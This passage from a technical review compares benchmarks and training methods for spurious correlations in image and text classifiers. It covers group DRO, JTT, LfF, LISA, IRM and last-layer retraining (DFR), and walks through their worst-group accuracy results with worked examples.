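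The table shows test accuracy in the 2023 experiments for ERM with two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. It also shows the best result in each column among six training methods with ResNet-50. Random guessing would give 25%.

| | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
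| ERM, ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| ERM, ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |
| Best method, ResNet-50 | 89.7% | 81.1% | 80.4% | 85.8% | 67.8% | 68.9% |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new images in the same proportions as the training data. Lynch and colleagues also tuned them on held-out training data, where they all score almost perfectly, so tuning could do little to steer a method away from the shortcut. This is a much harder test than tuning on the balanced validation set of Waterbirds, and probably closer to what practitioners face.

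ERM's mistakes followed the backgrounds. In the hard one-to-one version of Spawrious, its most common error was labeling dachshunds as Labradors, and the test dachshunds stand in snow, where the training Labradors had been. The difficulty levels are less well supported. Lynch and colleagues set them by testing ERM on various arrangements and offer no theory of why one is harder than another. With the larger network, ERM did better on the hard many-to-many version than on the medium one.

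Spawrious measures something slightly different from Waterbirds. Its published score is accuracy over the whole test set, and the test combinations of breed and background never occur in training, so reweighting the training images cannot supply them. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) still includes both hard versions of Spawrious among its tests.

### More classes and more than one shortcut

SpuCoAnimals again uses real photographs, drawn from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. It is part of SpuCo, a software package that the BigML group at UCLA maintains for testing methods against spurious correlations. Joshi and colleagues described it in 2023. The four classes are landbirds, waterbirds, small dog breeds and big dog breeds. Each class tends to appear on a particular background, and there are eight groups in all.

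*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports that ERM averaged 80.3% on this set but got only 8.3% on its worst group. Group DRO raised the worst group to 36.7%, and training on equal numbers from each group raised it to 41.1%, but both methods' averages fell to about 50%. On CelebA, by contrast, group DRO kept an average above 92%. One possible reason is that size is hard to judge in a photograph, so a network that can't use the background has little else to help it tell a small breed from a big one. As with MetaShift, the name covers more than one task. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), for example, uses only the two classes of dog.

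UrbanCars keeps two classes but adds a second shortcut. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier work assumed a single shortcut, whereas real images contain many. In their composite images, a classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars by body type, while both the background and a second object correlate with the class. Each image has labels for body type, background and second object. According to the paper's supplement, the training set already has 4,000 images of each class, so balancing the classes, which helped a lot on CelebA, can't help here.

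Two shortcuts create very small groups. If each held for 95% of a class, independently of the other, only 0.25% of the class, or 10 images out of 4,000, would contradict both.

*Peel, Don't Whack* measured what happens when one or both cues point to the wrong class. The table shows its results converted to accuracies, averaged over three runs with a ResNet-50. Sebra and ShortcutProbe are earlier methods. Peel is the paper's own method, used here with a hand-made list.

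| | Training proportions | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | 90.2% | 88.4% | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| Sebra | 91.9% | 88.1% | 77.1% | 68.7% | 60.3% |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| Peel | 97.3% | 96.8% | 95.2% | 97.8% | 94.1% |

ERM loses 8 to 10 points when one cue misleads and 61 when both do. This makes sense if the network adds up the evidence from the two cues, because when only one misleads, the other still points to the right class. A benchmark that varied only the background would therefore have made this network look fairly robust.

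Li and colleagues' main finding was that methods which suppress one shortcut make a network rely more on others. Sebra's results fit that pattern. A misleading background lowered its accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 8.3 for ERM, but a misleading object lowered it by 14.8 points, compared with 10.1 for ERM. The object figure varied by 8 points between runs, so this is only suggestive. Three other methods that work without group labels (EIIL, SPARE and CSI) left worst-group accuracy between 23% and 32%. Peel's 94% comes from a test by its own developers, and anyone writing the list by hand must already have a good idea of the shortcuts.

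### Twenty classes in twenty styles

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built *Stylized Meta-Album* to have many more groups than four or eight. They took 20 classes from each of 12 existing sets of photographs, which cover subjects such as birds, plant diseases, aircraft and satellite views. They then collected 20 styles, some of them kinds of painting and some natural scenes such as clouds, with 40 example pictures each. Every photograph exists in all 20 styles, which gives 400 groups per set and 4,800 in total.

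The repainting method, AdaIN, passes a photograph and a style picture through a network, adjusts the mean and variance of the photograph's features to match those of the style picture, and turns the result back into an image. It takes about 0.02 seconds per image, while a higher-quality alternative takes over a minute. To check that the subject stays recognizable, Mussard and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy on repainted and original images. The styles they kept all preserved more than 80% of the original accuracy. They use style to stand for changes that affect a whole picture at once, and their real examples are aerial photographs from different seasons and microscope slides with different stains.

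The training set makes style misleading by pairing each of K selected classes with one of K selected styles. It includes all the images of those K pairs but only a fraction μ of the images in each of the other K(K − 1) groups. The validation and test sets are balanced, and all versions of one photograph stay in the same split, so a network never trains on a test photograph in another style.

They compared seven training methods on eight of the sets, with K from 2 to 12 and μ from 0.05 to 0.2. Simple methods did well. Among methods that use group labels, discarding images until all groups are equally large (SUBG) was competitive with group DRO and did best on average. Without group labels, balancing the classes did about as well as Just Train Twice, which trains again on the examples that a first network got wrong. Group labels helped most at small μ, where SUBG sometimes did much better than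 the other methods. At larger μ, the methods performed about equally. The ranking of the methods also changed with both K and μ, so a ranking from a benchmark with four groups may not hold for one with a hundred.

As K grew, ERM caught up, and at K = 12 no method without group labels clearly beat it on any of the eight sets. Mussard and colleagues conclude that diversity itself reduces bias, because a network trained on each class in many styles learns to rely less on any one style.

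Their design makes this hard to separate from a simpler effect. All the groups of a class start out the same size, so after the cut the paired style makes up

1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ)

of the class. With μ = 0.1, that is 91% at K = 2, 77% at K = 4, 59% at K = 8 and 48% at K = 12. The shortcut gets weaker as the number of styles rises, and ERM would be expected to gain from that alone. A fairer test would hold the paired style's share fixed while K grows. There is also a less encouraging reason for the methods to converge. On the harder sets, worst-group accuracy fell close to zero as K grew, for most methods alike, and it becomes a poor guide for tuning when there are so many small groups. Mussard and colleagues did better at K = 4 and above by tuning SUBG on the average of its three worst groups.

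### Control, naturalness and size

Total size can be deceptive in these collections, as the table shows.

| | Images come from | Classes | Contexts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Tagged photographs | 410 | 1,853 tags | 113,018 |
| NICO++ | Search engines | 80 | 10 shared, 10 more per class | 232,400 |
| Spawrious | A text-to-image model | 4 | 6 backgrounds | 152,064 |
| SpuCoAnimals | ImageNet | 4 | 8 groups in all | Over 10,000 |
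| UrbanCars | Composites | 2 | Background and second object | About 9,000 |
| Stylized Meta-Album | Repainted photographs | 12 sets of 20 | 20 styles | 2,859,980 |

The nearly 2.9 million images in Stylized Meta-Album come from about 143,000 photographs, each repeated in 20 styles. MetaShift has thousands of subsets, but its cat and dog task uses only 1,700 training images because few tagged photographs show cats outdoors.

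Real photographs make it harder to say why a classifier fails. An outdoor cat may be smaller in the frame, half hidden or in poor light, so a low score on outdoor cats could reflect harder pictures as well as reliance on the setting. With composites, researchers can change the context without changing the object. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, ERM changed its answer on 22.9% of UrbanCars images when researchers swapped only the background, and on 18.0% when they swapped only the second object. These figures measure reliance on each cue directly, which ordinary photographs don't allow.

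Constructed images vary less than real ones. *MiMu* (2025) criticizes UrbanCars because its shortcuts always have the same position and size, unlike the objects that appear near cars in real photographs. To get closer to real conditions, *MiMu*'s experiments train networks on natural ImageNet photographs and use edited images, with random backgrounds or watermarks, only for testing. The networks relied much more on some shortcuts than on others, and watermarks were among the weak ones, so two shortcuts in the same benchmark may differ greatly in strength. AdaIN can leave visible artefacts, as Mussard and colleagues acknowledge. Stable Diffusion may also tend to add details that the prompt didn't request, such as thicker coats on dogs in snow.

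These differences in construction may be one reason the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, as Bell and colleagues found.

In 2025, *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced Animals MetaCoCo, a set of natural images selected from the larger MetaCoCo collection, with 26 animal classes and eight kinds of background for each. This set instead tests whether a classifier can detect that an animal belongs to none of the classes it was trained on, even though the background looks familiar. The paper also tests on Spurious ImageNet, an earlier set of real photographs that contain only the misleading cue, such as a bird feeder with no bird, but that networks still assign to an ImageNet class.

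## How do the main methods for raising worst-group accuracy work?

Under ERM, the 56 images of waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the training weight in Waterbirds. Most of the methods in the comparative studies raise that weight by drawing the rare images more often, multiplying their loss or blending them with other images. They differ mainly in how they find the rare images. Some need a group label for every training image, while others estimate which images are rare from a network's mistakes.

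### Balancing classes or groups

The simplest approach is to balance the training data and then train as usual. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) studied four versions of it in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. SUBY discards random images from the larger classes until every class is the size of the smallest, and SUBG does the same for groups. RWY and RWG keep every image but draw images from small classes (RWY) or small groups (RWG) more often, so that each class or group makes up an equal share of the training batches on average. SUBY and RWY need only class labels, while SUBG and RWG need a group label for every training image.

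The table shows the composition of the Waterbirds training set before and after subsampling. RWY and RWG give the same shares as SUBY and SUBG, but use all 4,795 images.

| | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 4,795 |
| Equal classes (SUBY) | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2,226 |
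| Equal groups (SUBG) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 224 |

On Waterbirds, balancing the classes leaves 95% of each class on its usual background, so the shortcut works as well as before. This is probably why balancing helped so little there in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. Balancing changes more on CelebA, where only 2% of the men in the training set are blond. Drawing the two classes equally often raises that share to about 11%, so a network gains less by predicting "not blond" for every man.

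SUBG removes the link between bird and background but discards most of the data. The smallest group has 56 images, so the method keeps 56 from each of the four groups. That leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the data, and only 56 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. SUBG should fail when the smallest group has only a handful of images. With SUBY, if a rare group belongs to a large class, random discarding may remove nearly all of it, which Idrissi and colleagues suggest as a reason for the method's poor results.

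RWG repeats the rare images instead. In one epoch (as many draws as there are training images), it draws each waterbird on land about 21 times on average, but draws only about 29% of the landbirds on land at all. As Idrissi and colleagues point out, a short run of RWG therefore resembles subsampling.

Reweighting images and discarding them have different effects when training runs for long enough. A linear classifier that can separate the classes perfectly, trained for long enough on the usual loss, converges to the boundary with the widest margin. Only the images closest to that boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies. Reweighting doesn't change which images are closest, so it ends up at the same boundary as ERM. Discarding images can remove support vectors and so move the boundary.

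The proof covers only linear classifiers, but Idrissi and colleagues saw the same pattern in large networks. They compared their best models with the best they could get using only weak regularization, meaning a small penalty on large parameters and no early stopping. Averaged over two image and two text datasets, the restriction lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.0 points for RWG and 1.5 points for SUBG.

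*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a further reason why discarding data can help a linear classifier. If extreme examples are fairly common, a large group will contain more of them than a small group, and its extreme examples will push the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups the same size removes this imbalance.

Both kinds of group balancing can discard or downweight harmless data. In MultiNLI, negation words appear in only a small share of the sentence pairs, so most of the data affected was harmless. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that this is why balancing did worse than group DRO on that dataset.

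### Group DRO and its moving weights

Balancing fixes the weights before training, whereas group DRO adjusts them as the losses change. Its objective is

min_θ max_q Σ_g q_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average training loss of group g, and the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. This is the same as minimizing the loss of the worst group.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, first describes the idea as a loop: calculate every group's loss, train only on the worst group, and repeat. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm that jumped to the worst group in this way unstable in some settings. Theirs starts with equal weights and shifts them gradually, in four steps:

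1. Draw a group at random, with equal chances, then an image from that group, and calculate the loss.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight.

*CTC-DRO* (2025) describes the version for batches of images, which updates each group's weight q_g using the group's average loss L_g in the batch. The network then takes one step to reduce Σ_g q_g L_g.

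The table works through two updates of this kind with invented losses and η = 1. Every weight starts at 0.25.

| | Loss, first step | Weight after first step | Loss, second step | Weight after second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.3 | 0.078 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.8 | 0.231 | 1.0 | 0.316 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.6 | 0.514 | 0.7 | 0.520 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.140 | 0.2 | 0.086 |

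In the first step, the weight of waterbirds on land becomes 0.25 × e^1.6 = 1.238. The four new weights add up to 2.408, so dividing by that sum gives waterbirds on land a weight of 1.238 / 2.408 = 0.514. The network is then trained on a weighted loss of 1.06, 78% of which comes from waterbirds on land. With the same losses, ERM would train on an average loss of 0.19, only 10% of which would come from that group.

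After the network's parameters change, landbirds on water have the highest loss, and their weight rises from 0.231 to 0.316. Waterbirds on land still have the largest weight, because each group's weight depends on the sum of its past losses. In practice, the shifts are smaller and build up over thousands of steps. With the η = 0.1 that Idrissi and colleagues used, the first step would have raised the weight of waterbirds on land only to 0.27.

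This long memory can be a drawback because losses are usually largest early in training. *STaR-DRO* (2026), a variant, divides each group's smoothed loss by the average over the groups in the batch, so the update depends on how hard a group is relative to the others.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The proof assumes a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, but neural network losses aren't convex.

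With a convex loss, some set of fixed group weights always leads to the group DRO solution, although finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. Suppose a network can end up in one of three states, with losses on two groups of 0.6 and 0.6, 0 and 1.0, or 1.0 and 0. For any weights that sum to 1, the even state has a weighted loss of 0.6 and one of the uneven states has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so minimizing the weighted loss never leads to the even state. Group DRO does, because the worst-group loss is 0.6 in the even state and 1.0 in the other two.

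Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and it will probably fail when the groups don't capture the shortcut. It is also vulnerable to labeling errors. If many of a group's labels are wrong, its loss may stay high whatever the network learns, and its weight will keep growing while the other groups' weights shrink.

### Why group DRO needs regularization

A network that fits every training image perfectly has a loss near zero in every group, so it already satisfies the group DRO objective of minimizing the highest group loss. The updates stop because e^(η × 0) = 1 leaves the group weights unchanged and there is hardly any loss left to reduce. The gap between training and test accuracy is still much wider for the rare groups, but it isn't part of the objective, which contains only training losses.

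Idrissi and colleagues show how this gap can arise in an artificial problem with one core feature, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 noise features. ERM used the spurious feature to classify the majority groups and the noise features to memorize the minority examples. It made no training errors, but the noise features did not help it classify new examples.

The remedy is to stop the network from fitting every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to do this separately. They raised the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. They also tried stopping training early, after one epoch on the two image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in these 2019 experiments, which used ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for MultiNLI.

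| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |
| Best of a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

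Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO does not improve on ERM under standard training, but their figures show a 17-point gain on Waterbirds, a slight gain on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. Weighting groups during training may therefore help even a network that ends up fitting all its training data, though not reliably.

With strong regularization, the images a network gets wrong depend on its training objective. Under strong weight decay, ERM correctly classified 35.7% of the worst training group in Waterbirds, while group DRO correctly classified 97.5%. Most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to the test set. The kind of regularization also matters. For BERT on MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, but early stopping did.

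Even then, the smallest group in Waterbirds had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a handicap to each group's loss before comparing the groups:

L_g + C / √n_g,

where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen by tuning. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. The gain on CelebA was only 1.1 points.

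The wider search also included a version of RWG, which draws from each group equally often. It came within 3.4 points of group DRO on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, but fell below ERM on MultiNLI.

Later work has narrowed the claim about regularization. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that a network can learn good features without strong regularization, as long as researchers refit its last layer on balanced data afterwards. Regularization may therefore mainly affect how the last layer uses the features.

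### Learning from a network's mistakes

*Just Train Twice* (JTT) needs no group labels in the training set. It trains a network with ERM for a limited time and records which training images that network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same data, with each misclassified image repeated a fixed number of times. The idea is that a network learns the shortcut first, so its early mistakes are mostly images that contradict the shortcut.

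The first network's list of mistakes on Waterbirds included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Based on the rates in *Just Train Twice*, the list had about 257 images: the 49 waterbirds on land, 69 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and about four landbirds on land. More than half the images therefore followed the shortcut, with a background that matched the bird. The first network probably misclassified the waterbirds on water because waterbirds are the rarer class.

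Removing the waterbirds on water from JTT's list of misclassified training images lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points, so JTT seems to work mainly by roughly rebalancing groups and classes.

If each listed image appeared 50 times (an invented figure), waterbirds on land would rise from 1.2% to about 14% of the training data. Among the birds on land, the share of landbirds would fall from 98% to about 60%. The background would still carry some information about the type of bird, but much less.

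JTT depends critically on the length of its first training run. If the run is too short, the network's mistakes have little to do with the shortcut, and if it is too long, the network fits every image and the list of misclassified images is empty. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and dropped when it was shorter or longer. Researchers usually choose the length using a validation set with group labels, so JTT still needs some of these labels. It should also do badly when many training labels are wrong, because the first network's predictions will tend to differ from those labels, and the second network will then train on them many times over.

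CVaR DRO, an older method included in the comparisons, minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training images that currently have the highest loss. It reselects these images at every step, and the selection is unstable. On the Waterbirds dataset, between 1% and 10% of the selected images showed waterbirds on land, compared with 19% of the images on JTT's fixed list. JTT's accuracy also fell when its list was updated every 10 to 20 epochs.

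Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) based it on an experiment with handwritten digits in which 99% of the training images had a colour that matched the digit. A network trained to name the digit was right on only 50% of images with unrelated colours, compared with 96% after training without the correlation. When the task was to name the colour, the same correlation did no harm. A spurious correlation seems to mislead a network only if the correlated attribute is easier to learn than the class.

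LfF deliberately makes the first network biased by training it with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each image's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an image at p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at p = 0.1. Images that the network already finds easy dominate, and it becomes more and more reliant on the shortcut.

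The second network trains on the usual loss, with each image weighted by

W = ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B and ℓ_D are the losses of the biased network and the second network on that image. A waterbird on land with ℓ_B = 3 and ℓ_D = 1 gets a weight of 0.75. A landbird on land with ℓ_B = 0.05 and ℓ_D = 0.2 gets 0.2.

When Nam and colleagues trained LfF's first network with the usual loss instead, LfF lost almost all of its advantage over ERM, because that network also learned part of the real task. LfF should fail for the same reason whenever the core features are as easy to learn as the shortcut. Like JTT, it uses no group labels in training but usually relies on them for tuning.

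### Blending images

LISA adapts mixup, a technique that trains a network on blends of two images. A blend of images x_i and x_j with labels y_i and y_j is

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j,

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Ordinary mixup chooses the pairs at random, and on Waterbirds 53% of random pairs would be two landbirds on land. Only about 10% would include an image from a minority group.

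LISA instead chooses pairs that share a class or an attribute. When it blends a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water, the label stays "waterbird" while the background becomes a mixture, so the background is a poor predictor of the class. When it blends a waterbird and a landbird that are both on water, the background stays the same and the label is mixed in the same proportion as the birds.

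Blending images also makes memorization harder, since the network rarely trains on exactly the same picture twice. In *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2023) blend random pairs and give more weight to the part of the loss that comes from a minority image. They argue that by hindering memorization, the constant supply of new images keeps the weights from losing their effect late in training.

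LISA needs group labels for the training set to choose its pairs. It also can't add new birds to the minority group, because it reuses the same 56 waterbirds on land in many blends. This may be why LISA lost the most accuracy in the shifted version of Waterbirds, where the test set showed other species on land.

### Features that work in every environment

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs training data from several environments, such as collections of photographs from different places. The aim is to learn features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment.

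Suppose two collections of birds are the same size, with both classes equally common in each. In the first, 95% of the birds are on their usual background, and in the second, 75% are. A classifier that uses only the background has the lowest overall loss if it is always 85% confident, which makes it underconfident in the first collection and overconfident in the second. If its raw output is multiplied by w, the slope of the loss with respect to w at w = 1 is −0.17 in the first collection and +0.17 in the second. These slopes cancel out, so ERM leaves the classifier unchanged.

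IRM squares each slope before adding them, and uses the total as a penalty:

Σ_e [ L_e + λ (slope of L_e at w = 1)² ],

where L_e is the loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Here the squares add up to 0.06. A classifier that used the bird, and was right 90% of the time in both collections with matching confidence, would have a slope of zero in each and pay no penalty.

IRM therefore needs environments in which the shortcut differs in strength. If the background were equally reliable in both collections, it would pass the test as easily as the bird. Waterbirds has no separate collections, and treating its two backgrounds as environments would make IRM penalize the core features too, unless the network could recognize the birds perfectly. In the training set, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those on land, so when the features a network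 detects leave any doubt, a bird with those features is more likely to be a waterbird if it is on water.

A large network can also avoid the penalty by fitting every training image, because the loss and its slope are then close to zero in each environment, whichever features the network uses.

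## Does the failure lie in the learned features or in the last layer?

In an image classifier, the layers before the last turn the image into a list of numbers called features (2,048 in a ResNet-50). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to reach a decision. Group DRO, JTT and LISA train all the layers. If ERM's features already describe the bird well and the last layer gives the background too much weight, refitting only the last layer can fix the problem with much less computation.

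### What ERM learns about the birds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds. They used ERM to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

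| Training images with a matching background | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds classified the birds about as well as the others when the background was removed. It had learned the core features, but the background outweighed them in its predictions.

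A second measurement suggests how this happens. On Waterbirds, the network's raw output for an image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. As an invented example, if positive numbers mean "waterbird", a waterbird on land might get +2 from the bird and −3 from the background. The total is −1, so the network predicts "landbird". If a new last layer reduced the background's contribution to −0.5, the total would be +1.5 and the prediction would be correct, with no change to the features.

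Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing in small networks that they trained from scratch, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, and the bottom object determined the class. When the digit matched the class in every training image, ERM scored 0% on the worst group. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck, which is much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1. When the digit matched the class in 99% of training images, a new last layer worked for all three kinds of object. So the core features can be missing, but in these experiments that happened only when the digit predicted the class perfectly and the bottom object was much harder to learn.

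### Deep feature reweighting

Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has five steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary training set, with no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and use the rest of the network to calculate the features of every validation image.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset of the validation set, discarding images at random as SUBG does. On Waterbirds this gives 4 × 133 = 532 images, and on CelebA 4 × 182 = 728.
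4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

For two classes, with yᵢ equal to +1 or −1 and zᵢ the features of image i, step 4 finds the weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The second term penalizes large weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%, because there are only 532 images to fit 2,048 weights. The penalty's strength, λ, is the only setting to tune, and Kirichenko and colleagues chose it by fitting on half of the validation set and checking on the other half. Averaging helped most on CelebA, where one draw gave 85% and an average of three gave 88.6%.

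Worst-group accuracy with a new last layer depends surprisingly little on how well the original network does. With stronger weight decay, ERM scored 24.1% on the worst Waterbirds group, but training a new last layer on the same network raised this to 88.0%.

### Whose labels, and how many?

DFR's scores are not directly comparable with those of most other methods. Group DRO uses the validation set only to choose settings, whereas DFR also trains on it. On Waterbirds, that gives DFR 133 extra training images of waterbirds on land.

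Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all methods in this literature need a validation set with group labels for tuning, and that anyone who has such labels should use them to find a better model. This is sensible practical advice, but a comparison between methods needs a control with the same information, and they ran two. In the first, they refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the training set. In the second, they did the same but left the minority groups out of the ERM stage, so those images were used only in the refit.

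The table shows worst-group accuracy on four datasets. CivilComments is a text dataset for detecting toxic online comments, and its attributes are mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. SSA uses the labelled validation set to guess the missing group labels of the training set.

| | Group labels used in fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
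| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| SSA | Validation | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
| DFR on training images | Training | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| DFR on training images, minority groups kept for the refit | Training | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
| Group DRO | Training | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

With the same labels as group DRO, plain DFR trails by 1 point on Waterbirds and by 6 to 12 points on the other three datasets. Keeping the minority groups for the refit closes the gap on CelebA and leaves one of 3 to 5 points on the text datasets. DFR and SSA, which both learn from validation labels, come out about even. Much of DFR's advantage over its own training-set version therefore comes from fresh data. (The DFR scores of 90.2% and 80.7% in the comparison by Jo and colleagues match the weaker version, on training images.)

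Fresh images matter because the network memorizes its training images. Once it has fitted all 56 waterbirds on land, its features for those images already lead to the right answer, so a last layer refitted on them has few mistakes to learn from. New waterbirds on land get different features. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the features and saw this mismatch for the minority groups only when the refit reused images from the first stage.

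### Are group DRO's features any better?

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to measure the quality of learned features. They trained networks with ERM, group DRO and two kinds of reweighting, then fitted a new last layer for each one on the same balanced validation images. The extra labels don't favour any method, because every network gets them.

On Waterbirds, ERM reached 68.8% worst-group accuracy and group DRO reached 90.6%. After the last layer was refit, ERM reached 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the specialized methods beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after the refit.

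Group DRO's 22-point lead disappeared when both networks had a good last layer. Better bird features should have kept it ahead, so nearly all of the lead must have come from how its last layer weighted the features. The best group DRO runs also gained nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that their last layer was already close to the best available. The exception was FMoW, the satellite dataset, where the validation images come from later years than the training images and so carry information about the test period.

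The same test explains some of the trouble with regularization. In many group DRO runs, worst-group accuracy collapsed late in training, and a new last layer restored it. The network still encoded the core features, but its last layer no longer gave them enough weight. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refit, about 5 points below the best setting, and the highest afterward.

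Training choices still affect the features. On FMoW, worst-group accuracy after the refit was 30% with mixup, which blends training images, and 42% without it, perhaps because satellite images lose too much detail when blended. The choice of pretrained network also made a large difference. But group DRO and reweighting, which researchers designed for this problem, did not noticeably improve what a linear layer could read out of the features.

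### Shifts where a new last layer didn't help

Yang and colleagues doubted that ERM's features are good enough for every kind of subpopulation shift. They split training into the same two stages and varied each one separately. For each stage, they compared ordinary training, sampling evenly from each group, and weighting each image by the inverse of its group's size. They averaged the results over the datasets in each category of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

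| | Spurious correlation | Class imbalance | Attribute imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing while learning the features | −0.3 | −0.2 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Balancing while fitting the last layer | +8.1 | +11.9 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

The results in the first two columns agree with Izmailov and colleagues, but the third column is evidence against them. Under attribute imbalance, balancing the last layer gave no improvement, and balancing the features gave a small one. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are sufficient only for certain shifts.

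The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the noise, as ERM's score on MultiNLI alone had a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three runs. The experiment also probably balanced classes instead of groups, because Yang and colleagues' methods do so when group labels are unavailable, which was the default setting, and they mention no exception here. MultiNLI, their main example of attribute imbalance, has three classes of almost equal size, so balancing them has almost no effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues balanced the groups in MultiNLI, a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points, from 65.9% to 74.7%. The zero in the table may therefore reflect missing group labels more than poor features.

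Their separate scores for DFR are consistent with this. Without group labels, DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds but only 73.7% on CelebA, well short of the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues got on CelebA with group labels. This difference between the datasets is expected if the refit used validation images, as in the original method. The backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set are balanced, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. In the CelebA validation set, balancing the classes leaves blond men at about 6% of the blond images.

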